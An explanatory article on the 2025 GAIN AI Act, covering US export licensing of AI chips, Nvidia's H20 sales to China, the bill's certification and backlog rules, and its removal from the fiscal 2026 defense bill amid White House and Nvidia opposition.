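# The GAIN AI Act: chip export priority for American buyers and its removal from the fiscal 2026 defense bill

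## Why did senators want American chip buyers served first?

The GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act) was a 2025 proposal in the US Congress that would have made chipmakers such as Nvidia offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the proposal. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its annual defense bill, but congressional negotiators dropped it from the final law that December.

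### How Washington licenses chip exports

Most American goods can be exported without government permission. The exceptions are mainly goods with military uses, which the Commerce Department lists by their technical characteristics in the Commerce Control List. To send a listed item to a restricted destination, a company must first get an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the rules and decides the applications. Whether a chip needs a licence therefore depends on what it can do and where it is going.

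BIS brought the chips that train and run AI models under these controls in October 2022. Gregory Allen, of the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains in the CSIS paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that the first version set limits on processing power and on the speed of the links between chips, but restricted only chips that exceeded both. Nvidia slowed the links, kept the processing power, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. BIS rewrote the limits in October 2023 to stop those sales.

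The new limits used two measures. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) gives a score of about 16,000 for Nvidia's H100, which no Chinese company could legally buy. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Limiting density stops makers from avoiding the first limit with small, efficient chips that customers buy in larger numbers.

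Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the export-control thresholds. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives its speed as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Multiplying the two numbers gives a score of 2,368, and the controls began at 2,400 for chips with a density of 1.6 or more. They also covered chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more, so Nvidia had to keep the H20's density below 3.2 as well.

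BIS had not limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. Bandwidth matters most during inference, when a finished model is answering questions. To produce each new word or piece of a word, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, and the fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic. A chip with modest processing power and fast memory can therefore be poor at training a model and very good at running one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, argued in *The H20 Problem* that the H20 was such a chip, about 20% faster than the H100 at inference with a small fraction of its processing performance. Inference had also become more important by then, because developers were using it to generate training data and to let models reason at length before answering.

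### The H20 in 2025

By spring 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered some 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, according to IFP. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to ship the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to a securities filing by Nvidia (2025). Nvidia treated the requirement as a ban and announced a $5.5 billion charge. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered the MI308, a comparable chip from AMD.

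Three months later the administration reversed its position. Nvidia announced late on 14 July that the government had assured it of licences for the H20, Fortune reported the next morning. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had met President Trump in Washington earlier that month.

In August, Nvidia and AMD reached an arrangement with the government that had little precedent in export control. They could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers, and the government would take 15% of the proceeds. The terms were still unsettled on 27 August, when Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that officials had "expressed an expectation" of the 15% but had published no regulation. A few Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. Kress also said Nvidia was still seeking permission to sell chips from its newest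 generation, Blackwell, in China, so senators who disliked the H20 decision had reason to expect approval of more advanced chips.

Once the bill appeared, people constantly brought up another reversal from the same months, the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had issued the rule in January 2025, in its last week. It set up a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips and, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the first export controls on the trained parameters of AI models. It sorted countries into tiers, with light treatment for close allies, caps for most others and a bar on countries such as China and Russia. Companies were due to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its enforcement staff not to enforce it. The Bureau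 of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule burdened American companies and insulted the dozens of countries in the second tier. Opponents of the GAIN AI Act would later call it a return of the Diffusion Rule, which helped their case because the president had already scrapped the original.

### Were American buyers really waiting?

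The sponsors wrote at the start of the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), printed in the Congressional Record, that demand for advanced AI chips "far exceeds the supply" and that Americans wait many months for the latest ones. They also wrote that American chip developers are selling to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and that making those chips takes up production capacity that could serve Americans.

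The senators' claim about current sales was the weakest part of their argument when they wrote it. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* puts China at 13% of Nvidia's 2024 revenue, against 47% for the United States. But Kress had just told investors that China was down to a low single-digit percentage of data-center revenue, and that no H20 chips had gone there under the new licences. The senators were describing what would happen once Nvidia delivered chips under those licences.

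Supporters had two pieces of evidence that buyers were waiting for chips. Huang had said on the August call that "everything's sold out," and, according to a report, customers had booked all of Nvidia's Blackwell output about 12 months ahead. *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, written by Chris MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites both.

Two claims that Nvidia's chips were sold out are weaker evidence of a shortage than they sound. Huang said that H100s and H200s were sold out while answering an analyst's question about growth, and he then described large cloud companies renting capacity from one another and start-ups "scrambling to get capacity". He was describing a tight rental market. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reports that Nvidia later distinguished between the chips it sells and the computing time that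 cloud companies rent out. The claim about Blackwell chips came from Morgan Stanley analysts who had met Nvidia's managers in October 2024. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs sold out for 12 months* explained that a customer who had not yet ordered would get nothing until late 2025. By the time of the bill, that report was almost a year old, and it described a product that was only just reaching the market.

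Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, went further, writing that months of waiting may be normal for advanced chip orders and that heavy demand for cloud access is a separate matter from whether Nvidia can supply new chips. The August call offers some support for his view, since one analyst there put the time from starting a silicon wafer to delivering a finished rack of servers at 12 months. If that is right, a buyer could wait 12 months even without a queue.

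Later sales figures support Nvidia's distinction for its older chips. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?*, which IFP published in March 2026, studies the H200, the strongest chip of Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s together fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later, while the median price of renting an H200 rose over 2025 from about $3.20 an hour to about $4.00. Customers wanted to rent Hopper chips but were buying few of them. By contrast, IFP cites a reported backlog of 3.6 million Blackwell units in late 2025, which is hard to explain as ordinary delivery time.

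Opponents also argued that chips were not the bottleneck. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. The trade lawyer Thomas Howell quotes him in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*. In October, Amazon's chief executive suggested that power might be the constraint, and Microsoft's finance chief told investors that the company had been short of space or power rather than processors. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) relies on both statements, and Brookings discloses that Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors. A buyer without the space or power to run a chip loses nothing if the chip goes to China. But Amazon and Microsoft are two of Nvidia's largest customers, and Amazon's chief executive added that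 the bottleneck might move to chips at some point. The senators had written about start-ups, small businesses and universities, which are presumably further back in the queue.

### Whether one chip costs another

Suppose the shortage was real. It still would not follow that an H20 sold in Shanghai takes anything from a buyer in Texas.

In March 2025, six months before the bill, Allen argued that any chips Nvidia sold to China would come "at the expense of customers elsewhere", who he thought were overwhelmingly American. Since 2022, he said, Nvidia's sales had depended on how many chips its manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, could make, and every chip had several willing buyers. Larry Ellison of Oracle described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Huang to take more of their money. Allen was defending export controls in general, though, and mostly had in mind the powerful chips that everybody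 wanted, whereas the H20 was made only for China.

Nvidia said in early September, "Selling H20 has no impact on our ability to supply other NVIDIA products." Brian McGrail, of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replied in Transformer that the distinction between the H20 and the chips Americans buy made little sense, because they share components and factories, and Nvidia could make more Blackwells instead of H20s.

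Who is right depends on whether anything in the supply chain is short. An AI chip needs processed silicon wafers, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging that joins the two, and whichever runs out first limits output. If that is packaging, every H20 packaged uses capacity that could have gone to a Blackwell, even though the two chips have different buyers and very different performance. If nothing is short, Nvidia can order more of everything, and its statement is true.

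The best evidence on this is IFP's 2026 study, which supports McGrail. The H20 belongs to the Hopper generation, like the H200, and TSMC packages Hoppers and Blackwells with the same technology. The manufacturing processes for their main silicon also share 85 to 90% of their tools. TSMC executives described packaging in the third quarter of 2025 as "very tight" and sold out into 2026, so at least one shared input was scarce while Congress was considering the bill. IFP estimates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, a Blackwell model that uses the same memory stacks. That ratio may not hold for the H20, whose memory may differ. But whatever the exact ratio, using scarce capacity for H20s would produce relatively little computing power, because the H20 was much weaker than the H200.

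Selling chips that already exist uses no factory time. In August 2025 Nvidia had enough H20s on hand for perhaps $2 billion to $5 billion of sales that quarter, and its claim of "no impact" is plausible for those chips. It is less plausible for the additional chips that Kress said Nvidia could build if orders and licences came in. Even the existing stock had some value outside China, since Nvidia had sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer elsewhere in the previous quarter.

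The senators' evidence of waiting lists concerned H100s, H200s and Blackwells, but the chip that Nvidia had just been allowed to sell to China again was the H20. Letting Americans buy H20s first would help them only if they wanted H20s. The senators had a stronger complaint that Nvidia might be using factory capacity to make H20s instead of the chips Americans were waiting for.

### Onto the defense bill

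Banks submitted the proposal on 2 September 2025, for himself and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, as an amendment to the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026. The NDAA is the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes military spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, while most stand-alone bills never reach a vote, so sponsors attach unrelated measures to it. Opponents must then get the measure removed or oppose the whole defense bill.

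## What would the bill have required of a chipmaker?

Under the GAIN AI Act, a chipmaker applying for a licence to export advanced AI chips to China would have had to certify that it had offered them to American buyers first and that the sale would not leave American orders unfilled. BIS would have had to reject any application without that certification.

The wording changed considerably in the autumn of 2025. Banks's September amendment was SA 3714. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 5885 in the House on 31 October, and Banks introduced S. 3150 in the Senate on 6 November. The Senate bill's co-sponsors included Warren, the Republican Tom Cotton and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer.

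The Senate passed the September version, before the November revisions. Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee, had included it in his manager's amendment to the defense bill, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate approved the defense bill by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The advocacy group FDD Action places the GAIN AI Act in Subtitle H of Title LVIII. The wording may differ in places from SA 3714, since the Congressional Record (2025) for 9 October lists Wicker's substitute text as "modified".

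### The certification

Under S. 3150, the chipmaker would first have to publish a notice inviting Americans to ask about chips that would otherwise go to a Chinese customer, then wait at least 15 business days. An American buyer who asked for some or all of the chips would come ahead of the Chinese customer if the buyer took "material steps" to complete the purchase within 15 business days of asking. BIS would define "material steps" by regulation, and a signed order or a deposit would presumably qualify. If an American asked on the last possible day, the sale could be on hold for six weeks.

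SA 3714 would have required chipmakers to make the same offer more publicly. Once a chipmaker decided to sell to China, it would have had to announce the price and quantity, and Americans could have bought any part of the order on those terms. BIS would have had to build an online portal where Americans could see planned sales and ask to buy, and its procedures would have had to let small requests add up to the full quantity.

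The November bills did not include a portal, and they would have barred federal officials from choosing one American buyer over another. If two American buyers wanted the same chips, the chipmaker would have chosen between them, so the bills would have allowed Nvidia to serve Microsoft before a startup or a university.

Finding no American taker was only part of the certification. The chipmaker also had to state that:

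- it had no backlog of American requests for the chip or a comparable one;
- it could not foresee the export causing such a backlog, or reducing the capacity available to make chips for Americans;
- it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

The September version required a company to certify that it "cannot foresee" a backlog, with no time limit. BIS was to set penalties for misrepresentation, so a cautious lawyer might have refused to sign. The November bills limited this promise to the 12 months after the export and to what the company could "reasonably foresee" from material information it already had. That information includes what the company tells its investors, so the certification would be harder to sign if the chief executive said on an earnings call that everything was sold out.

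Under all three texts, BIS would have had to deny an application without a complete certification, but having one would not have entitled a chipmaker to a licence. BIS could still have refused the licence on national security grounds, even if it found that the company had treated American customers well.

### Which chips it covered

The November bills apply to chips and products that BIS already lists as advanced AI hardware, and to anything functionally equivalent. They also apply to any data-center chip that meets one of these tests:

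- total processing performance of 4,800 or more;
- total processing performance of 2,400 or more, with a performance density of 1.6 or more;
- total processing performance of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of 3.2 or more;
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 or more, or a sum of the two of 1,700 or more.

The H20 stays just under the processing limits but exceeds the bandwidth limit, which Tom's Hardware names as the reason the bill would have covered it. For the L2, a smaller Nvidia chip, Tom's Hardware says the reason is performance density. More powerful chips, such as the H100 and H200, easily exceed the processing limits, and the B300, a Blackwell chip, scores about 60,000. The bill would also have covered the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia was developing for China, since MacKenzie describes it as more powerful than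 the H100.

SA 3714 mentions the figure of 4,800 only in its opening "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force, which urged the Commerce Department to deny export licences for chips at or above that score. The binding part of the amendment has no separate test at 4,800, although Tom's Hardware reported that such chips could not leave the country at all. Moolenaar's September proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), did include one, as do both November bills. The separate test makes little practical difference, because a chip that scores 4,800 can stay below a density of 1.6 only if its relevant area is more than 3,000 square millimeters.

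Banks and Moolenaar left the sense of Congress out of their November bills. Under those bills, a chip as powerful as the H200 would have faced the same procedure as the H20, and Congress would not have advised BIS to refuse it.

### What changed in November

| | SA 3714 (September) | H.R. 5885 (House) | S. 3150 (Senate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence required for | Exports to all but three groups of countries | Buyers in a country of concern, or with headquarters or an ultimate parent there | Same as the House bill |
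| Certification required for | Countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, and countries hosting or planning to host their military or intelligence facilities | All buyers who need the new licence | Same as the House bill |
| Chips not made or marketed for data centers | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Time for Americans to respond | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
| Meaning of backlog | No definition | Documented orders late by normal commercial standards | Same as the House bill |
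| Commercial secrets | Seller announces price and quantity | No specific protection | No duty to publish customers, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices |
| BIS may add technical limits | No provision | After 24 months | After 36 months |
| Exemption for trusted United States persons | None | Yes | Yes |

The September licence rule covered most of the world, including countries not considered hostile, but exempted three groups of countries on the Commerce Department's lists, mostly allies and partners. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the chipmakers' trade group, complained in a letter to congressional leaders on 5 September that the amendment would extend restrictions to more than 140 new countries and to chips for gaming consoles. The sponsors largely addressed both complaints in November, when they limited the new licence to buyers tied to countries of concern and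 excluded chips not made or marketed for data centers.

The meaning of "country of concern" also changed. In SA 3714, the certification rule covered China because of the American arms embargo. "Country of concern" was an additional category for countries that the Director of National Intelligence found to host, or intend to host, a military or intelligence facility of an embargoed state. Djibouti, which has a Chinese naval base, would presumably have qualified. A chipmaker could not have worked out the full list itself, because it depended on intelligence assessments. The November bills define the term using the Commerce Department's published lists of embargoed and terrorism-related destinations, and add Hong Kong and Macau by name.

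The narrower November bills were stricter in one respect. The September certification depended on where the chips were going, so a sale to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia might have needed a licence but no certification. Under the November bills, the nationality of the buyer's parent company also matters, so the same sale would need both. Banks told Bloomberg Government in late October that the changes had made the measure "stronger in a lot of ways" (*Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill*, 2025).

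American cloud companies got something in return. Under the existing rules they needed licences to send advanced chips to their own data centers in many countries. The November bills would have waived those requirements for a "trusted United States person", as long as the chips went to a country that was not of concern and stayed under the company's ownership and control once in operation. To qualify, a company had to:

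- meet security standards designed to stop anyone from stealing or diverting the chips;
- keep at least half of its covered computing power, measured by total processing performance, in the United States;
- have no more than 10% of its ultimate ownership in the hands of entities from countries of concern;
- undergo an annual audit or attest each year that it complied.

S. 3150 also calls for a preference for chips from factories that help revive American semiconductor manufacturing. A company such as Microsoft, with many American data centers, could probably have met the 50% condition easily, but a young company that wanted to build mainly abroad could not have.

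The new definition of backlog probably mattered most to chipmakers. The September text did not define the word, and the Semiconductor Industry Association had warned that the long time it normally takes to make a chip to order might count as a backlog. Under the November bills, a request counts only if a purchase order, contract or other ordinary commercial document records the quantity, price and delivery time, and the chipmaker has missed, or will miss, "commercially standard production and delivery lead times".

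That protects a company whose customers are waiting only because the product takes a year to make. It also leaves BIS to decide what is standard when the whole industry is short of capacity. If every customer has to wait 12 months, BIS could call 12 months the standard, and Nvidia could be sold out for a year without legally having a backlog. If BIS used delivery times from before the shortage, a large share of Nvidia's American orders might count as late.

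### Selling 10,000 chips to a Chinese cloud company

Suppose S. 3150 is in force and a chipmaker plans to sell 10,000 older-model data-center chips to a cloud company in China. The chipmaker publishes its notice. An American startup asks for 3,000 of the chips and pays a deposit within 15 business days. The chipmaker must give the startup preference, which leaves 7,000 for the Chinese company.

No other American wants those 7,000 chips. But the chipmaker also sells a newer model that uses the same packaging lines, and an American university is still waiting for 200 of them after the normal delivery date. S. 3150 requires the chipmaker to certify that it has no backlog for the chip it is exporting, or for a comparable one that depends on much the same manufacturing process, facilities or supplies. If the newer model is comparable, the chipmaker cannot truthfully certify this, and BIS must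 deny the licence to export any of the 7,000 chips to China.

The sizes of the two orders make no difference, and neither does whether the export caused the university's delay. The 7,000 chips might have been sitting in a warehouse for months, in which case keeping them there would not get the university its 200 any sooner. The chipmaker could sell the 7,000 chips elsewhere, subject to the usual licences, or deliver the university's order and apply again.

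A chipmaker might also argue that the two models are not comparable, since one is far more powerful than the other. The bill does not define "comparable." The argument would be easier to make under the House bill, whose test for existing backlogs does not mention production processes. Under either bill, BIS would have had to give guidance.

Suppose the university's chips arrive on time and no other American order is late. The chipmaker still cannot certify if, over the next 12 months, making the older model would take packaging capacity away from American orders for the newer one. This condition is easier to meet if the chips are already finished. The chipmaker must also check that the Chinese company is not getting a better price than its American customers. It can submit a complete application for the 7,000 chips only after meeting these conditions, and BIS may still refuse it.

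### Objections to the design

The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that chipmakers would find it "virtually impossible" to make the certification, so the priority rule would work as a ban. Its president, John Neuffer, wrote that any American could halt an export indefinitely, "even by signaling an interest in procurement". This slightly exaggerated the rule, since SA 3714 required an actual request to buy on the announced terms. But the amendment did not require the buyer to follow through, so a competitor could have requested chips it never meant to buy. In November, the sponsors added a requirement that buyers take material steps within 15 business days and told BIS to write rules for requests made in bad faith.

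These changes do not help a chipmaker that is behind on its orders. A single late order is enough to create a backlog, and Nvidia reportedly had a very long queue for Blackwells in late 2025. S. 3150 would probably have blocked Nvidia's sales of H20s and H200s to China for as long as that queue lasted, unless BIS defined normal delivery times generously or comparable chips narrowly.

Supporters of the bill might have accepted these limits on sales to China. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) described it to Senate leaders on 9 September as a "pragmatic, pro-innovation measure" that put American customers ahead of geopolitical competitors. On that view, a company should not sell to China until its waiting American customers have their chips. Supporters could also point out that Nvidia denied that its foreign sales hurt American customers. If those customers were getting their chips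 on time, the company should have had little trouble certifying it.

This reply works for the conditions about future orders and capacity, which concern the export's effects, but not for the ban on existing backlogs, which applies even when the export has no effect on American buyers. A narrower bill could have blocked only exports that would delay an American order. Officials would then have had to trace each sale's effect through Nvidia's supply chain, and a chipmaker could dispute the findings for a long time. The sponsors chose a test that is easier to check but blocks some harmless sales.

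Brookings objected in December that the certification would make it harder for chipmakers to get fair market prices. The September and House texts offer some protection, because an American buyer would have had to accept the terms on offer. If a Chinese company agreed to pay 30% above the usual price, an American buyer would have had to pay the same. S. 3150 gives preference to an American who "requests to purchase" and does not mention matching the terms. Unless BIS filled the gap by regulation, an American buyer might have claimed the chips at the usual price, costing the chipmaker the premium.

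The ban on better terms for foreigners would also restrict prices. A chipmaker could charge Chinese customers more than Americans but never less, so it could not clear unwanted stock by discounting it only in China. This would probably cost the chipmaker little while demand is strong. It would lose much more from sales blocked by a backlog.

Some of the September objections about business secrets also still applied. The Semiconductor Industry Association had said that the bill would force companies to publish confidential information about prices and customers. S. 3150 rules that out, but the House bill has no such protection. Even under S. 3150, chipmakers would presumably have had to share terms privately with anyone who asked, because an American buyer can hardly decide whether to take an order without knowing the price. The association had also complained that the bill would freeze technical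 limits that were already outdated. The November bills let BIS add new limits after two or three years, but they do not mention raising or removing the old ones. As ordinary data-center chips improved, more of them would have come under the rule.

Nvidia objected that the bill would bring back the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "self-defeating" and "based on doomer science fiction" in a statement to Tom's Hardware. Howell likewise wrote for CSIS that the bill would "resurrect key features" of that rule. The comparison fits the September amendment fairly well, since the rule and the amendment both required licences for most of the world and exempted favored countries. But the amendment set no caps on the number of chips a country could buy and no controls on trained models, and it required priority for Americans only when the chips were going to embargoed countries or countries of concern.

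By November the sponsors had dropped the near-worldwide licence requirement, which removed most of the bill's resemblance to the older rule. CSIS describes that rule as intended to keep at least half of American companies' AI-relevant production for domestic users. The bill's trusted-person exemption would even have loosened existing controls for American companies abroad. The exemption resembled the older rule in one respect, because a company that wanted it would have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. A company that did not want the exemption could have gone on applying for licences as before.

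## Why was it left out of the final defense law?

Congressional negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill in private in late 2025, after the White House asked them to. Nobody voted on the removal, so the reasons have to be inferred from the timetable, anonymous press accounts and what each side stood to gain.

### Two defense bills, one with the measure

The House and the Senate each pass their own version of the NDAA and then negotiate a common text. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, proposed the chip measure as an amendment to the House version, but Mondaq reports that it was blocked from a floor vote. The Rules Committee normally decides which amendments the House may consider, and it approved the terms for this debate by 9 votes to 4 (House Rules Committee, 2025). The House passed its defense bill on 10 September, by 231 votes to 196. According to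 Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025), the bill contained neither the GAIN AI Act nor the Chip Security Act, another proposal on AI chips.

The measure was already in Wicker's Senate text, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spent part of September urging Republican senators to remove it. The administration argued that the rule would burden foreign buyers and drive them to other suppliers, particularly Chinese ones, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). On 17 September, Warren and seven other members of Congress put pressure on Sacks by questioning whether he had exceeded the 130 working days a year that his temporary government post allowed.

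The Senate passed its bill on 9 October with the measure inside, despite Sacks's opposition. The 77 to 20 vote is weak evidence of how many senators wanted the measure. Wicker had put it in a package of amendments that Washington Technology describes as noncontroversial, and few senators would have opposed the whole defense bill over one chip provision.

The White House tried again during the negotiations. Axios' *White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports* (2025) reported on 19 November that the Office of Legislative Affairs, which handles the president's business with Congress, had joined Sacks's effort. Officials were calling important lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, to tell them to oppose the measure. Axios now put the measure's chances at "slim to none". Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports*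 (2025) described the same campaign a day later.

On 3 December, Bloomberg reported that the measure was not in the negotiated bill. Two sources also told Nextgov/FCW that they did not expect it in the final text (*Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*). Some headlines said that Congress or the House had "rejected" the measure, but no vote to reject it took place. Congressional leaders released the text late on Sunday, 7 December, without the GAIN AI Act or a ban on state AI laws that Trump had wanted. The defense bill was signed on 18 December, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, and became Public Law 119-60.

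### Who wanted it

The measure had unusually broad support in the Senate. Besides Warren, Cotton and Schumer, the original cosponsors of Banks's November bill included Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. Cotton, the third-ranking Senate Republican, had endorsed the proposal in September. Mintz also counts Wicker and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, among its backers. The two lead that committee and would normally head the Senate's side of the negotiations, so the measure probably did not fail for lack of support among Senate negotiators.

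Outside Congress, American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, signed the September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation to Senate leaders.

Support from the cloud companies came later. The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-November that Microsoft had publicly backed the measure and that Amazon's cloud unit was supporting it in private conversations in the Senate. BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports*, which relays the story, also lists the AI developer Anthropic as a supporter. Meta, Google and Trump had not taken a position, according to Business Recorder (2025).

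The GAIN AI Act would have put cloud companies ahead of Chinese buyers for scarce chips. It would also have weakened their competition abroad, because Alibaba and Huawei, which also rent out computing power, would have had fewer American chips. The Washington Post opinion piece *Trump’s Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports* suggests that this prospect changed some companies' minds, and points out that Microsoft had earlier opposed the AI Diffusion Rule.

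The third gain was the licence exemption for trusted United States persons, which investingLive (2025) names as a reason for the companies' support. The timing fits this explanation, since the sponsors added the exemption shortly before the Journal's report. A company planning to build data centers around the world might have wanted the exemption even if it had no trouble buying chips.

Other AI developers had reason to keep quiet. MacKenzie, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that a company wanting chips from Nvidia would not want to speak out, because "they can move you to the back of the line." He was campaigning for the bill and gave no example of Nvidia doing this, though fear of it would be enough to keep a customer silent.

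### Nvidia's campaign

Nvidia said the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist" and would restrict competition in every industry that uses mainstream computing chips. The New York Times (2025) reported on 9 September that the company was also presenting the Republican-sponsored rules as the work of left-wing "doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and that this had shocked Republicans who favored the rules. The newspaper also reported that Nvidia could make up to $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year.

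Banks used the campaign as an argument for his bill. He said that Nvidia was spending "literally millions of dollars" in Washington to lobby against it, and that the company's opposition made him "very suspicious" (Daily Caller News Foundation, *Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*).

Part of this can be checked because companies have to disclose their federal lobbying spending every quarter. Nvidia spent $940,000 in the first quarter of 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative, a data company that republishes the disclosures, and $1.9 million in the third, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). A shareholder proposal published by ICCR, a coalition of investors, puts the total for the first three quarters at $3.46 million, which leaves about $620,000 for the second.

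| Quarter of 2025 | Nvidia's federal lobbying, all subjects | Stage of the GAIN AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $940,000 | Not yet proposed |
| April to June | About $620,000 | Not yet proposed |
| July to September | $1.9 million | Proposed on 2 September |
| October to December | $1.44 million or $1.46 million | Senate passage, negotiations, removal |

The last quarter has two figures because Quiver Quantitative lists two disclosures with the same wording, one for $1.46 million and one for $1.44 million. One presumably corrects the other, so adding them would count the same spending twice. With either figure, the year's total is about $4.9 million. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites a matching total from Bloomberg and describes it as seven times the 2024 figure. The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, puts the total at $4.97 million.

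So $5 million is about right for all of Nvidia's federal lobbying in 2025 but too high for its lobbying against this bill. Nvidia spent nearly $1.6 million of that before the bill existed. The remaining $3.4 million or so includes spending in July and August, when there was still no bill, and spending on other issues.

The disclosures do not break down the spending by bill. For the last quarter, Nvidia listed the Chip Security Act, both defense bills "including S.A. 3505", export rules, quantum computing, energy, competition policy and workforce development. It did not list the GAIN AI Act by name, and Banks's amendment had a different number, SA 3714. A separate disclosure of $80,000 for the third quarter, also on Quiver Quantitative, mentions artificial intelligence issues in both defense bills. Banks may have been right about "millions", but the records are also consistent with a much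 smaller sum.

Lobbying money is a poor explanation for the outcome. Amazon spent $17.89 million on federal lobbying that year and Microsoft spent $9.36 million, together more than five times as much as Nvidia, yet they were on the losing side. Their spending, like Nvidia's, also covered many other subjects.

Nvidia's better asset was probably Huang's access to the president. On 3 December he met Trump to discuss export controls, and he also met members of Congress. Outside House Speaker Mike Johnson's office, he told reporters that he was in town to "answer questions about AI", according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reports that he called the GAIN AI Act "even more detrimental to the United States" than the Diffusion Rule and said lawmakers were "wise" to back away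 from it. It also says that lawmakers removed the measure not long after he met the president.

If Huang changed anyone's mind about the bill, he most likely did so before the meetings. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025), time-stamped 12:50 p.m. that day in Washington, already reported that the measure was missing from the text. Two weeks earlier, Axios had treated it as almost certain to fail.

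His influence also had limits. Axios reported that he had asked Trump to raise AI chip sales with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and that the request caused a fight inside the administration and failed. Key cabinet members opposed selling even a weakened Blackwell to China.

### Sacks's case for selling

Sacks calls himself a China hawk, and he defended chip sales as a way to beat China. Some premises of his argument are stronger than others.

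Sacks's argument starts from the claim that China can increasingly make its own chips. He said the Biden administration had based its rules on the assumption that China "couldn't produce enough chips for export", so the burden on American companies did not matter. In a post on 18 September, quoted in Inside Trade's *White House adviser* (2025), he wrote that it was time for Washington "to update its assumptions with regard to export controls." If he was right, refusing to sell a chip would mostly send the buyer to Huawei.

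If Huawei dominated the Chinese market, it could use the revenue and volume to expand abroad. "You just don't want to hand Huawei the entire Chinese market," Sacks said in an interview about the H20, reported by Wccftech, when Nvidia could win a large part of it with a less capable chip. He judged any export control by whether it helped the American "tech stack", meaning chips and the software and services built on them, dominate the world. CSIS quotes him asking, "What maximizes our global market share?" He wanted to avoid seeing poorer countries run Chinese models on Huawei machines within five years.

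The last premise is that the United States keeps leverage if Chinese AI systems run on American chips, which is how Khawam (2026) summarizes Sacks's view in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*. Developers who have written their software for Nvidia's chips need time and money to move it to Huawei's, and until they do, Washington can threaten to cut them off.

By this reasoning, any rule that slows sales is harmful, even if it eventually allows them. Sacks called excessive bureaucratic delays "a gift for Huawei". The argument could also justify selling chips stronger than the H20. Rhodium Group, a research firm, expected it to lead to a "sliding scale", with Nvidia selling stronger chips to China as Huawei's improved.

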